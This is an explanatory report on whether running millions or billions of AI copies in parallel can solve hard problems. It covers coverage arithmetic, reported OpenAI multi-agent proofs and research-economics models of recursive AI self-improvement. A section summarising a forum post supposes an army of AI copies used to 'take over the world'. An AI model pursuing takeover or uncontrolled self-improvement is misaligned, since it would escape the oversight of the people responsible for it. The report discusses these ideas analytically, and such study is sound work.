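# Solving hard problems by running millions or billions of AI copies in parallel

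## What it means to put many copies of an AI on one problem

An AI model is software, so anyone who has it and enough computers can run many copies at once. They can give a hard problem to a thousand copies, or in principle to a million or a billion. Some people conclude that an AI able to copy itself could solve almost any hard problem just by making enough attempts, including how to build a better AI or how to carry out an attack. Whether they are right depends on what the copies do and what kind of problem they are given.

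### What a copy is

The models are mostly large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. They read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, a very long list of numbers. During training, the developer runs the program on enormous amounts of text and practice problems and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its output. After training, the weights are stored in a file. To run the model, a computer loads the file and produces one token after another in reply to a user's text.

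A *copy* is one running instance of a model, with its own instructions. All copies of a model share the same weights. They differ in what they have read and written since they started, and in the randomness usually used to choose each token.

Running another copy of a trained model requires no further training, only inference compute, which is the computing power used to run the model. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), while each running instance needs only a few dozen. One group of chips can also serve many streams of work at the same time, so the number of copies can be much larger than a simple division of the chips suggests. By contrast, each additional human chemist takes another couple of decades to raise and educate.

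Running more copies of an AI requires no new training, but a million copies that each work for an hour use about a million times as much inference compute as one copy that works for an hour.

The figures of a million and a billion come from forecasts. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, defines a future "powerful AI" partly by whether the machines that trained it could run millions of instances of it. He matches that number to the computer clusters he expects by about 2027. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) extrapolate further in *From AGI to ASI*. They multiply the yearly gains from better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms to get growth of roughly tenfold a year. After ten years at that rate, the world could run ten billion instances for every one it can run today. They offer this as a hypothetical, and warn that more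 advanced models may each need much more computing power.

### Copying compared with speed, time and quality

Amodei's definition lists the number of copies separately from the model's speed, intelligence, and ability to stay on a task for days or weeks. These four are easy to confuse because each is a way to turn computing power into results.

A model that runs ten times faster finishes every task in a tenth of the time, including tasks made of serial steps, which must wait for the results of earlier ones. Ten copies running at ordinary speed won't necessarily do the same. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, uses the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person working ten times faster would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. The guide gives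 three reasons why adding minds differs from speeding one up: the task has to break into pieces that people can do at the same time, some effort is lost to communication, and a group can't produce any single piece as quickly as a fast individual.

Letting one copy work longer is a different approach. Current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and more reasoning often produces better answers. But each token depends on the tokens before it, so the model must write them in order. On difficult problems, the chain can run to hundreds of thousands or even millions of tokens, according to *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and the user has to wait for all of them.

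*Superintelligence 5* argues roughly that a single fast mind, given enough time, could match many copies by trying different approaches one after another. That seems right in principle, but *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that language models did better on mathematics and coding when they made separate attempts in parallel than when they made them in sequence. Of the three explanations the study tested, the best supported was that models working in sequence tried a narrower range of solutions. The models included Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5, which are no longer the newest, so the size of the gap may have changed.

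Making the model better means changing its weights, which changes every copy. Bostrom calls the extreme result of such improvement quality superintelligence, a system that can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all. To some extent, developers can reach the same performance with either more training compute or more inference compute. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that cutting training compute tenfold requires about ten times as much inference compute to match the original performance. The estimate has wide error bars, and the tradeoff typically holds only over a few factors of ten.

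Epoch AI assumes in its model that twice as many copies produce twice as much output. This is a sensible first approximation for a firm with a long queue of separate jobs. It is little help in predicting progress on one hard problem, where the second million copies may find nothing that the first million missed.

### Three ways to use N copies

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their study with a puzzle in which the goal is to make 24 from the numbers 6, 9, 9 and 10 using ordinary arithmetic. Suppose a hundred copies get this puzzle and none can see what the others write. One tries 10 × (9 − 6) − 9 and gets 21. Another tries 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9 and gets 24. These are *independent attempts*, and a single success is enough. The answers still have to be checked, and whatever checks them is called a *verifier*. Here the verifier is simple arithmetic. For other problems it may be a program that checks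 mathematical proofs, a set of software tests, a laboratory experiment or another model. Making N attempts and keeping the one that the verifier scores highest is called best-of-N. When success depends much more on the number of attempts than on insight into the problem, the method is brute force.

Another option is to split the problem into parts and give each copy one. In a geometry problem, two copies might each work out a distance, and a final formula would combine them. But every part has to succeed. If a job has ten parts, and each copy gets its part right 90% of the time with independent errors, then all ten come out right only 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Splitting the work saves time and can make it possible to do a job that is too long for one copy, but it does not by itself make the answer more likely to be right.

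Zhang and colleagues call these two patterns trial parallelism and subtask parallelism, and they measured how often each occurs in the reasoning of nine models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, trials made up more than half of every model's steps that could run side by side, ranging from 50.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.1% for GPT-5.5. The share was lower for every model on a second collection of mathematics problems. So on harder questions, the models spent relatively more steps trying alternatives and fewer dividing up the problem. The sample was small, only the first 100 problems of each set, and the researchers worked from summaries of the commercial models' reasoning because the companies hide the full version.

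The third way is to let the copies communicate. An *agent* is a copy that works through a task in steps and uses tools, such as code execution or web search. A *team* is a set of agents that can read one another's messages or results; the press often calls it a "swarm". When one agent in a team reaches a dead end, the others can avoid it, and they can also build on one another's partial results. Developers now train models to work in teams. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, giving them tools to send messages and encouraging them to reach goals together.

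Large runs usually mix the three. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes one such run, in which separate groups of agents pursued different versions of a problem. The successful group had about 10,000 agents.

### The arithmetic of independent attempts

Only the first of these uses has a simple formula. Let p be the chance that one attempt is correct. The attempt then fails with chance 1 − p. If N attempts are independent, they all fail with chance (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one of them is correct is what remains:

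coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

*Coverage* is the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which one. Ten attempts that each have a 10% chance of success give a coverage of 65%, because some sets of ten contain several successes and others contain none. When p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is small, coverage depends mainly on N × p, the expected number of correct answers. Coverage is about 63% when N × p is 1, and reaching 95% takes about 3/p attempts.

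| Chance of success per attempt | 1,000 attempts | 1 million attempts | 1 billion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, a million copies have a slightly better than even chance that at least one succeeds. But if each copy's chance is one in a trillion, even a billion copies will fail 999 times in 1,000. The outcome therefore depends heavily on p, the chance that a single copy succeeds, which nobody knows in advance for an unsolved problem.

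Researchers can estimate coverage on problems with known answers. For *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues collected many attempts at each problem and counted the correct ones. From that count they calculated the chance that a smaller random sample of those attempts would include at least one correct attempt. If 2 attempts out of 10 are correct, for example, a random 3 of the 10 include a correct one 53% of the time. The average of this chance over all the problems in a test is called pass@k, where k is the size of the sample. In their experiments, coverage rose with the number of attempts over four orders of magnitude.

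An average success rate can hide large differences between problems. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts across 100 problems. If it has a 1% chance on each problem, 1,000 attempts per problem would solve nearly all of them. But if it always solves one problem and never solves the other 99, 1,000 attempts per problem would still solve only one. The formula holds for a single problem with its own p, and more attempts don't help where p is zero.

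### The claim, and what it needs

The strong form of the claim is that an AI able to make enough copies of itself can solve almost any hard problem, because with enough attempts the copies will find any answer they have some chance of finding.

Brown and colleagues note that with unlimited attempts, a model that gives every possible text some chance above zero will eventually produce a correct answer to every problem that has one. Their title alludes to the infinite monkey theorem, in which a monkey hitting typewriter keys forever almost surely types any given text. They add that the method is practical only if coverage improves within a feasible budget, and useful only if somebody can pick out the correct attempts. The chance of producing a given text can be very small. If a model gives each token of one particular 100-token text a chance of one in ten, the whole text has a chance of 1 in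 10^100, and a billion attempts raise the chance of producing it at least once to about 1 in 10^91. Most problems have many acceptable answers, and a good model makes some of them far more likely than that, but how much more likely varies from problem to problem.

For the claim to hold outside the theorem, five things have to be in place:

1. Enough computing power to make the attempts in a useful amount of time. At one chance in a trillion, 95% coverage takes about three trillion attempts.
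2. Attempts that are not all alike. Copies with the same weights, the same instructions and no element of chance write the same text, so a billion of them amount to one. Even with chance added, the copies may share a misconception that sends them all the same wrong way.
3. A way to recognise a right answer. If one candidate in a billion is correct and nobody can tell which, the search has produced a very large pile of wrong answers with a right one somewhere in it.
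4. A problem that divides, if the work is too long for any single copy. Where each step needs the result of the previous one, extra copies have to wait.
5. A way to combine partial results, so that pieces from different copies fit together and a useful discovery reaches the copies that need it.

The 24 puzzle needs only the first three, because any one copy can write down the whole answer. A research programme or a large piece of software probably needs all five.

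The report next describes three views of the claim: that running many copies is enough, that the gains from parallel work are limited, and that the model's quality matters more than the number of copies. It then reviews the evidence on each condition.

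## The case that enough copies can solve almost any problem

The best-known statement of this view is in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which predates the models people now apply it to. Bostrom defined a *collective superintelligence* as a "system composed of a large number of smaller intellects" whose overall performance, across many very general kinds of work, far exceeds that of any existing thinking system. The glossary entry *Collective superintelligence* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives the full definition. No member of the group has to be brilliant, because the definition only concerns the group's performance.

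Human organisations are a weak version of this. *Superintelligence 5* lists several advantages from Bostrom's chapter that digital minds would have over them: an operator could duplicate the minds at will, the duplicates could have well-aligned goals because they are duplicates, and some kinds of digital minds could share memories. A million copies might start out wanting the same things and knowing the same facts, which a company with a million employees spends a great deal of effort trying to achieve.

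Some hard problems can't be divided among the copies, but Bostrom distinguishes what a system can do directly from what it can do by first building something else. This makes the view much stronger than it first looks, because if enough ordinary copies can design a faster or cleverer AI, they can eventually solve the problems that require one.

He doesn't claim that the group would choose its problems well. In a passage that organism.earth reproduces, he points out that a more collectively intelligent society isn't necessarily wiser. Wisdom here means roughly the ability to get the important things right.

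### Copies that help make better copies

Epoch AI makes an economic version of the argument, which it calls "train once, deploy many". It combines the assumption that doubling the number of copies doubles output with the tradeoff between training and inference compute. If a developer cuts training compute by a factor of x, output stays the same as long as inference compute rises by a factor of x^c. The rough estimate that ten times more inference compute makes up for ten times less training compute corresponds to c = 1.

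Now take a model and cut its training all the way down to one unit, which is a cut by a factor of T. To get the same output as before, the developer has to multiply the running compute by T^c. At that fixed level of training, output rises in line with running compute, so:

output is proportional to I × T^c

With c = 1, doubling the number of copies doubles the output, and doubling the training compute doubles it again, so doubling the whole stock of chips gives four times the output. Human economies get something similar when more researchers produce better technology, but AI can gain from replication as well as invention, because a trained model can be copied and a trained researcher can't.

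Epoch AI then imagines an economy in which AIs manufacture chips and all the new chips go back into training and running AIs. Growth in that economy keeps accelerating. With c = 1, doubling the number of chips also doubles the growth rate.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the extra returns can stop after some number of doublings, because the tradeoff has a limited range and any product needs some minimum amount of computing. It also lists as unrealistic its assumption that output grows in proportion to the number of AI workers. For a single hard problem, that assumption is the point in dispute.

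### An army of copies

*How large of an army could you make*, a post from an AI safety forum, examines a plan to build an AI at about human level, copy it "loads of times", and use the resulting army to make AI safe, take over the world or "do whatever needs to be done". It then considers how big the army would be.

The post estimates how many years of work the copies could do per day on the training computers alone. It divides the compute used to train the AI by the compute one copy needs for a year of work, then divides by the number of days the training took. For 2050, this gives about a million copies, each running at 100 times human speed. They would do the work of 100 million people, or roughly 274,000 years of work every day. The post puts all present research on AI capabilities at 547 years of work a day, assuming 200,000 researchers. The copies would therefore do about 500 times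 as much work as the field does now, and the post concludes that this would probably be "enough".

The 80% range covers three to six orders of magnitude, depending on the year. Most of the army's advantage comes from the speed of its members. At ordinary human speed, a million copies would be five times the present research workforce, which would guarantee little. In the post's example, a billion people given one second couldn't solve a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while one person given a billion seconds, about 31 years, should find it easy. Research tends to build on earlier research, so it may be enough like the olympiad problem to limit what an army of copies could do.

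One objection is that copies of one model will think alike because they were trained on the same data, so a million of them might be no more creative than one with more time. Proponents reply that a model learns from the writing of an enormous number of people, so it may be able to think in many different ways. The copies can also come to think differently if each has its own memory and works on its own part of the problem. Proponents add that even a million copies of one ordinary person could get a lot done.

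An example from human research supports that last reply. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the physicist Edward Witten on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. In the 1980s, Tadeusz Balaban developed techniques for proving that the theory is mathematically sound. Witten says the programme had no obvious fatal obstacles but was very complicated, and he believes that "ten Balabans" would have finished it by the 1990s. It wouldn't have mattered that all ten thought alike, because they already had a workable approach and mainly needed to do a lot of work. An unreleased OpenAI model has now completed this part of the problem, building on Balaban's techniques. The other part concerns the masses of particles. Witten sees no similar starting points there and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

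### The Navier–Stokes run

The strongest evidence for this view is a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, that OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without bound in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The official statement has four versions. The flow always stays smooth in versions A and B, and it can break down under a smooth outside force in C and D.

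OpenAI set a new internal model to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, after its researchers heard a rumour that someone had resolved two of them. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

OpenAI divided its agents into groups and gave some groups versions A and B and others C and D. Agents could message other members of their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The company also gave agents some problems it considered easier, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, a fluid's internal friction. Nearly 100 agents worked on this problem for about 50 hours and found that a flow can break down even with no outside force. OpenAI says the result was a surprise.

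In response, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. It switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. The effort grew from roughly 100 agents to as many as 10,000 at a time. Staff encouraged the groups of agents to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and add them to new prompts. The group that found the solution had received this kind of guidance.

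The work on Navier–Stokes produced a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then the agents had sent 2.7 million messages, or eight to nine every second, and generated about 130 billion output tokens, on the order of a hundred billion words. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument.

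People find this convincing because the problem was famous, excellent mathematicians had failed at it, and a large team of copies settled it in four days. The run also had most of what a large search needs: different starting points, a way to pass on partial results, and a strict check at the end.

But the agents built on earlier human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, and combine them into a new solution that has a singularity. The outside force was smooth in each layer, but the combined force could be too rough for the prize problem. The AI-assisted work seems to have supplied the missing step, a sequence of layers that keeps the combined force smooth.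 Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem statement, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

### Who has checked it, and who was first

Passing Lean's check is strong evidence that the theorem is true, provided that the theorem in the code is the prize problem, which people have to confirm. It's weaker evidence that the argument in OpenAI's accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, using a school-level example. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a correct proof with the correct factors, so the code passed the check even though the argument they had submitted was wrong.

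The written Navier–Stokes proof also differs from the Lean version. In one lemma, the paper claims a bound that requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result requires five and is therefore weaker. A bound on the pressure also differs between the two, as does the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues say only that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other, not that it is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a real solution. OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

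At the start of December 2026, people had not yet verified the Navier–Stokes solution with the same confidence as a later AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. It would have to wait anyway, because the rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and then two years of scrutiny, according to Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*.

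Who deserves credit is less clear. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. They published a breakdown result for the Euler equations with an outside force about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had started only after hearing about their work, and that he got no answer when he asked whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions. He also said he was not making an accusation.

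OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. The company considers it unlikely, but possible, that its models benefited from anonymised records of how the two mathematicians had used its products. In Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that the approaches "appear to be different". But Scientific American reported that only the Euler proof used a wholly different method, and that the Navier–Stokes proof used one similar to the pair's. In late November, Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* still reported both Buckmaster's suspicion and OpenAI's denial.

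The pair had already posted a 79-page paper on 20 November claiming that a flow can break down with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this a stronger solution than OpenAI's. Five days later, no outsider had reported confirming that the problem stated in their code is the real one, and the pair had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

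Whatever the truth about the data, the rumour alone was useful because it gave OpenAI reason to think AI could now solve problems of this kind. That judgement is a large part of deciding where to send 10,000 agents. A search that starts with that hint and the Madrid method is much more likely to succeed than one that starts without them.

### 64 agents and a fifty-year-old conjecture

Earlier in 2026, a much smaller team produced a proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture. The conjecture is that in any network of points and connecting lines where no single line holds two parts together, one can choose a set of closed loops that together run along every line exactly twice. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the 1970s. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that OpenAI's model did it in just under an hour, with 64 subagents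 (copies directed by a main agent) running in parallel.

The prompt mattered a lot. The model was told to assume that a complete proof exists, and was forbidden to reply that the conjecture is open or to look up whether anyone had solved it. Partial results didn't count. Most of the agents weren't told which approach looked most promising, so that they wouldn't all pursue it. Other agents looked for flaws in each candidate proof, using a list of common mistakes. The model was told to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up.

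Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, called the result "a very nice proof", short and elementary enough that someone could have found it in the 1980s. He suspects nobody did because the key step involves a small, counterintuitive twist. A mathematician would probably have tried the natural version first, seen it fail and concluded that the problem couldn't be that easy, whereas "the AI does not get discouraged and keeps trying small variations".

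This is close to an ideal example for people who think enough copies can solve almost any problem. Copies can easily supply persistence, which succeeded here after fifty years of human judgement about what was worth trying had failed. Bloom expects AI to settle more conjectures that existing theory is sufficient to resolve, given patience and belief. He also thinks that these are "likely only a small proportion of open problems", and that nobody can tell in advance which ones they are. He adds that AI companies are attacking many problems at once and reporting only the successes.

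He also traces the main ideas to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which OpenAI's paper does not cite. As with Navier–Stokes, the agents seem to have completed an approach that people had started.

### Thousands of agents on mouse genes

OpenAI's gene study is a different kind of evidence, because the agents weren't looking for a single hard answer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* reports that the company worked with PerturbAI and Scripps Research on data from millions of mouse brain cells in which researchers had disrupted different genes. Thousands of agents running GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, each took one genetic change, looked at how the cells responded and searched the scientific literature for an explanation. The system combined their findings into one "reasoning atlas". All this took 32 minutes,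 and the team estimates that people going through the same material one change at a time would need months to a year.

One lead concerns DCTN1, a gene linked to Perry syndrome, a rare disease with symptoms like those of Parkinson's. Disrupting DCTN1 made the genes for producing cholesterol more active. The agents connected this with earlier research in which cells made more cholesterol when they had trouble transporting it. Another lead is that disrupting Tsc1 had different effects from disrupting Tsc2 in some neurons of the cerebellum, even though the two genes work together. Scientists still have to test these ideas in the laboratory.

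This study did compare many agents with one. On the largest workload, a single agent cited 11 scientific references and the distributed agents cited more than 700. Human experts who didn't know which method had produced each report preferred the distributed agents' reports 75% of the time.

That's a clear win for the thousands of agents, but the claim it supports is fairly undemanding. The work was already divided into one gene per agent, and hardly any piece had to wait for another. A single agent that has to cover thousands of genes in one go will obviously skimp on each one. A harder test would let the single agent take the genes one at a time and use as many tokens in total as the thousands of agents did. The number of references measures how widely the agents read, which is only loosely related to whether they were right.

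### The missing comparison

OpenAI has reported no such comparison for its mathematical results. Nobody outside the company knows whether 1,000 agents, or 100 with more time, would have solved Navier–Stokes. The effort began with about 100 agents, but we can learn little from that because OpenAI changed nearly everything else along the way. By the end, the agents had a newer version of the model, the Euler solution and a digest of the other groups' best ideas. Any of these may have helped more than adding 9,900 agents did.

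Multiplying the number of agents by the hours they worked gives the longest that one copy would need to do the same amount of work alone, which is a rough guide to how much the extra copies helped.

| Run | Agents at once | Time taken | Same amount of work for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 88 hours | up to 100 years |
| Euler | nearly 100 | about 50 hours | up to 7 months |
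| Cycle Double Cover | 64 | under 1 hour | under 3 days |
| Mouse genes | thousands | 32 minutes | about 3 weeks per 1,000 agents |

Copying may therefore have saved a few days on Cycle Double Cover, and it may have made the Navier–Stokes result possible, since nobody would run one copy for a century. A century is an overestimate because the team took time to grow, and the true figure is lower still if many of the agents repeated one another's work.

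People, rather than the agents, also picked the problems and wrote the variants in that run. After the Euler result came in, they judged that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem and moved the agents to it. OpenAI's agents used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems in that effort, so roughly 170 billion went to work other than Navier–Stokes, and the company announced no solution to any of the other five Millennium problems at the time. A team that had kept its agents spread evenly over all six might have solved none.

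Researchers could settle this by running one copy, a hundred copies and ten thousand copies of the same model on the same problem, with the same prompts and the same total number of tokens each time. Each run would cost millions of dollars, which very few organisations could afford.

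## The case that parallel research has a ceiling

Economists have long studied how much faster research goes when more people do it. The model they use most goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones. Economists built it to study growth in whole economies, and AI forecasters have since used it to estimate what would happen if AIs did the research.

### The growth model

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the model's central equation as:

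Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and Ȧ (A with a dot) is how fast it is rising. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each one.

λ (lambda) measures how well research divides among people working at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the pace. If λ is 0, extra researchers add nothing. It usually lies somewhere in between, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating, which economists call stepping on toes. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is 1, for example, doubling the level of technology halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can produce.

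In this model, N copies of an AI make progress N^λ times as fast as one copy. The table gives this speedup as the equivalent number of perfectly additive copies, which never duplicate work or get in one another's way.

| λ | Effect of doubling the copies | 1 million copies equal | 1 billion copies equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times the pace | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times the pace | 4,000 | 250,000 |
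| 0.7 | 1.6 times the pace | 16,000 | 2 million |
| 1 | 2 times the pace | 1 million | 1 billion |

At λ = 0.6, a million copies finish a project about 4,000 times faster than one copy would. But since each copy works for about 1/4,000 of the time, together they use about 250 times as much compute as the single copy.

λ applies to the number of researchers, and their speed is a separate matter. The army of copies in the previous section would do 500 times as much work as today's AI researchers. If all of that came from extra copies, a λ between 0.5 and 0.7 would cut the gain in pace to between 22 and 78 times. But the army has only five times as many members as the present field, and each one works 100 times as fast. If the speed counts in full, the gain is between 220 and 310 times. Even that is probably too generous, since a researcher who thinks 100 times faster still has to wait for experiments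 to finish.

### Why more researchers get in one another's way

Duplication is the obvious reason for a λ below 1. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) offers another, that researchers have to keep up with each other. It models a community whose members act at random moments. A member whose turn comes makes a discovery if they are up to date, and otherwise spends the turn catching up. Each discovery leaves everyone else behind.

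If n of the N researchers are up to date, the chance that the next action produces a discovery is n/N. A million researchers therefore take roughly 1,250 actions between discoveries, nearly all of them spent catching up. Together they take a million actions in the time a lone researcher takes one, but the lone researcher never has to catch up with anyone, so they advance only about 800 times as fast. In general, the pace grows with the square root of N, which corresponds to λ = 0.5.

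The model treats catching up on a colleague's results and making new discoveries as equally quick. AI copies could read those results in seconds, so the model may underestimate their pace. If catching up were 100 times quicker, the same arithmetic would give a million copies about 8,000 times the pace of one. Returns would still diminish, however, with each further doubling at that size raising the pace by only about 40%.

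The study cites some evidence of this pattern in real research. Chu and Evans found that fields with more researchers make slower progress per researcher, even when the fields are equally mature.

Progress can still be very rapid when λ is below 1, provided the number of researchers grows fast enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for technology across the whole economy. With those values, and an estimate of growth in AI research effort that the paper describes as conservative, technology improves about 50-fold in the decade after AI research effort matches human research effort. The same improvement would take more than 300 years at the usual rate.

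### An estimate for teams of AI agents

In a post quoted by Understanding AI, Oxford University researcher Toby Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He notes that this is close to what economists find for human teams.

The newsletter reports the range but not the tasks or team sizes behind it, which matter a great deal when applying it to millions of copies. The difference between 0.5 and 0.7 changes the value of a million copies by a factor of 16 and that of a billion by a factor of 63. The largest run described so far, by the Navier–Stokes team, used a different model and had about 10,000 agents, a hundredth of the size of a team of a million.

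λ may also fall as a team grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests, crediting the economist Phil Trammell, that a fast-growing population of AI researchers might begin with the tasks that are easiest to divide. The tasks left for later copies would then be harder to share out. In that case, a λ measured on a hundred agents would overstate what the millionth agent adds.

But developers have only recently begun training models to work together, and the models' teamwork may improve. Understanding AI mentions research from Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, in which teams of agents helped most on long tasks where they could check their progress. Much AI research involves tasks like these, so λ for AI research could be higher than Ord's range.

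Noam Brown of OpenAI doesn't expect parallel experiments to make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, though he doesn't rule out three times faster. In the growth model with λ = 0.6, a threefold speedup takes about six times as much research input, and a hundredfold speedup takes more than 2,000 times as much.

### When AI research produces more AI researchers

So far the number of researchers has been a given. If AIs do all AI research, their discoveries can increase that number, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more copies.

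To model this, Ord lets A stand for the efficiency of AI software. The number of AI researchers, L, is then the available compute, C, multiplied by A. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

Ȧ = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, the percentage growth rate of A is now proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, every doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. An endless series of doublings would take less than eight times as long as the first, so in the model efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date. If β is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so percentage growth slows.

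A curve that becomes vertical is called a singularity, and Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects AI to follow one all the way up. The more modest claim is that such a curve could describe progress well until some other limit slows it.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares gains in efficiency to population growth because they increase the number of AI researchers available. Making each AI more capable doesn't directly increase that number. In this type of model, ideas keep getting harder to find, so a fixed population of researchers can't sustain even ordinary exponential growth.

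### The case for an explosion on existing chips

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research group Forethought argues that this loop could accelerate without new chips, which it calls a software intelligence explosion. Forethought expects that soon after AI can do the whole job of an AI researcher, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and that these could produce far more advanced systems within months.

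Forethought's main evidence is a comparison of two growth rates. In the model, when progress is steady, the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research workforce equals λ/β. So if AI software has improved faster than the workforce has grown, λ is larger than β, and the loop should accelerate once AIs are the workforce. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of both training and running language models doubles about every six months, and concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown.

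This argument doesn't require λ to be close to 1. A λ of 0.5 is enough if β is 0.3, while a λ of 0.9 is too small if β is 1. But λ still affects the timing. Suppose past growth shows that λ is 1.5 times β. Each doubling then takes 21% less time than the last if λ is 1, and 13% less if λ is 0.6. A lower λ also shrinks the initial jump in pace when the automated researchers arrive.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam says that in Forethought's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. He says that in another forecast, by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That corresponds to a λ of about 1.4, far above Ord's estimate for real teams of agents, and would mean that researchers make one another more productive on balance.

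Naam thinks the returns to larger teams may be weaker than any constant λ implies. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount, so going from a hundred million agents to a billion gains no more than going from one to ten. He argues that such returns would be too weak to keep the loop going. However, most of his evidence is about whether larger teams can solve harder problems, while λ measures how quickly they make progress, and a larger team could reach the same score much sooner without ever reaching a better one.

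Forethought's comparison also depends on data collected for other purposes. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates measure how efficiently developers train models, while the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently they can run them. Researchers also gained computing power while they improved the software, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to better software may have come from the extra computing power or been impossible without it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition for acceleration but has to leave open a key quantity, how strongly AI research effort responds to better AI.

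### Chips, training time and the length of the loop

Forethought considers two obstacles to its scenario. A fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training a new model can take months. Forethought thinks software improvements could help with both. If a better method lets researchers train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, they can run ten times as many experiments or finish a training run much sooner. Each generation of AI could then arrive faster than the one before.

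Ord calls the time needed to go once around the loop of AI improving AI the "generation time". If it can't fall below three months, there can be at most four generations in a year, however large each improvement is. The total gain in that year might be huge, but it would be finite. A true singularity, where the curve of progress becomes vertical, would need the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero.

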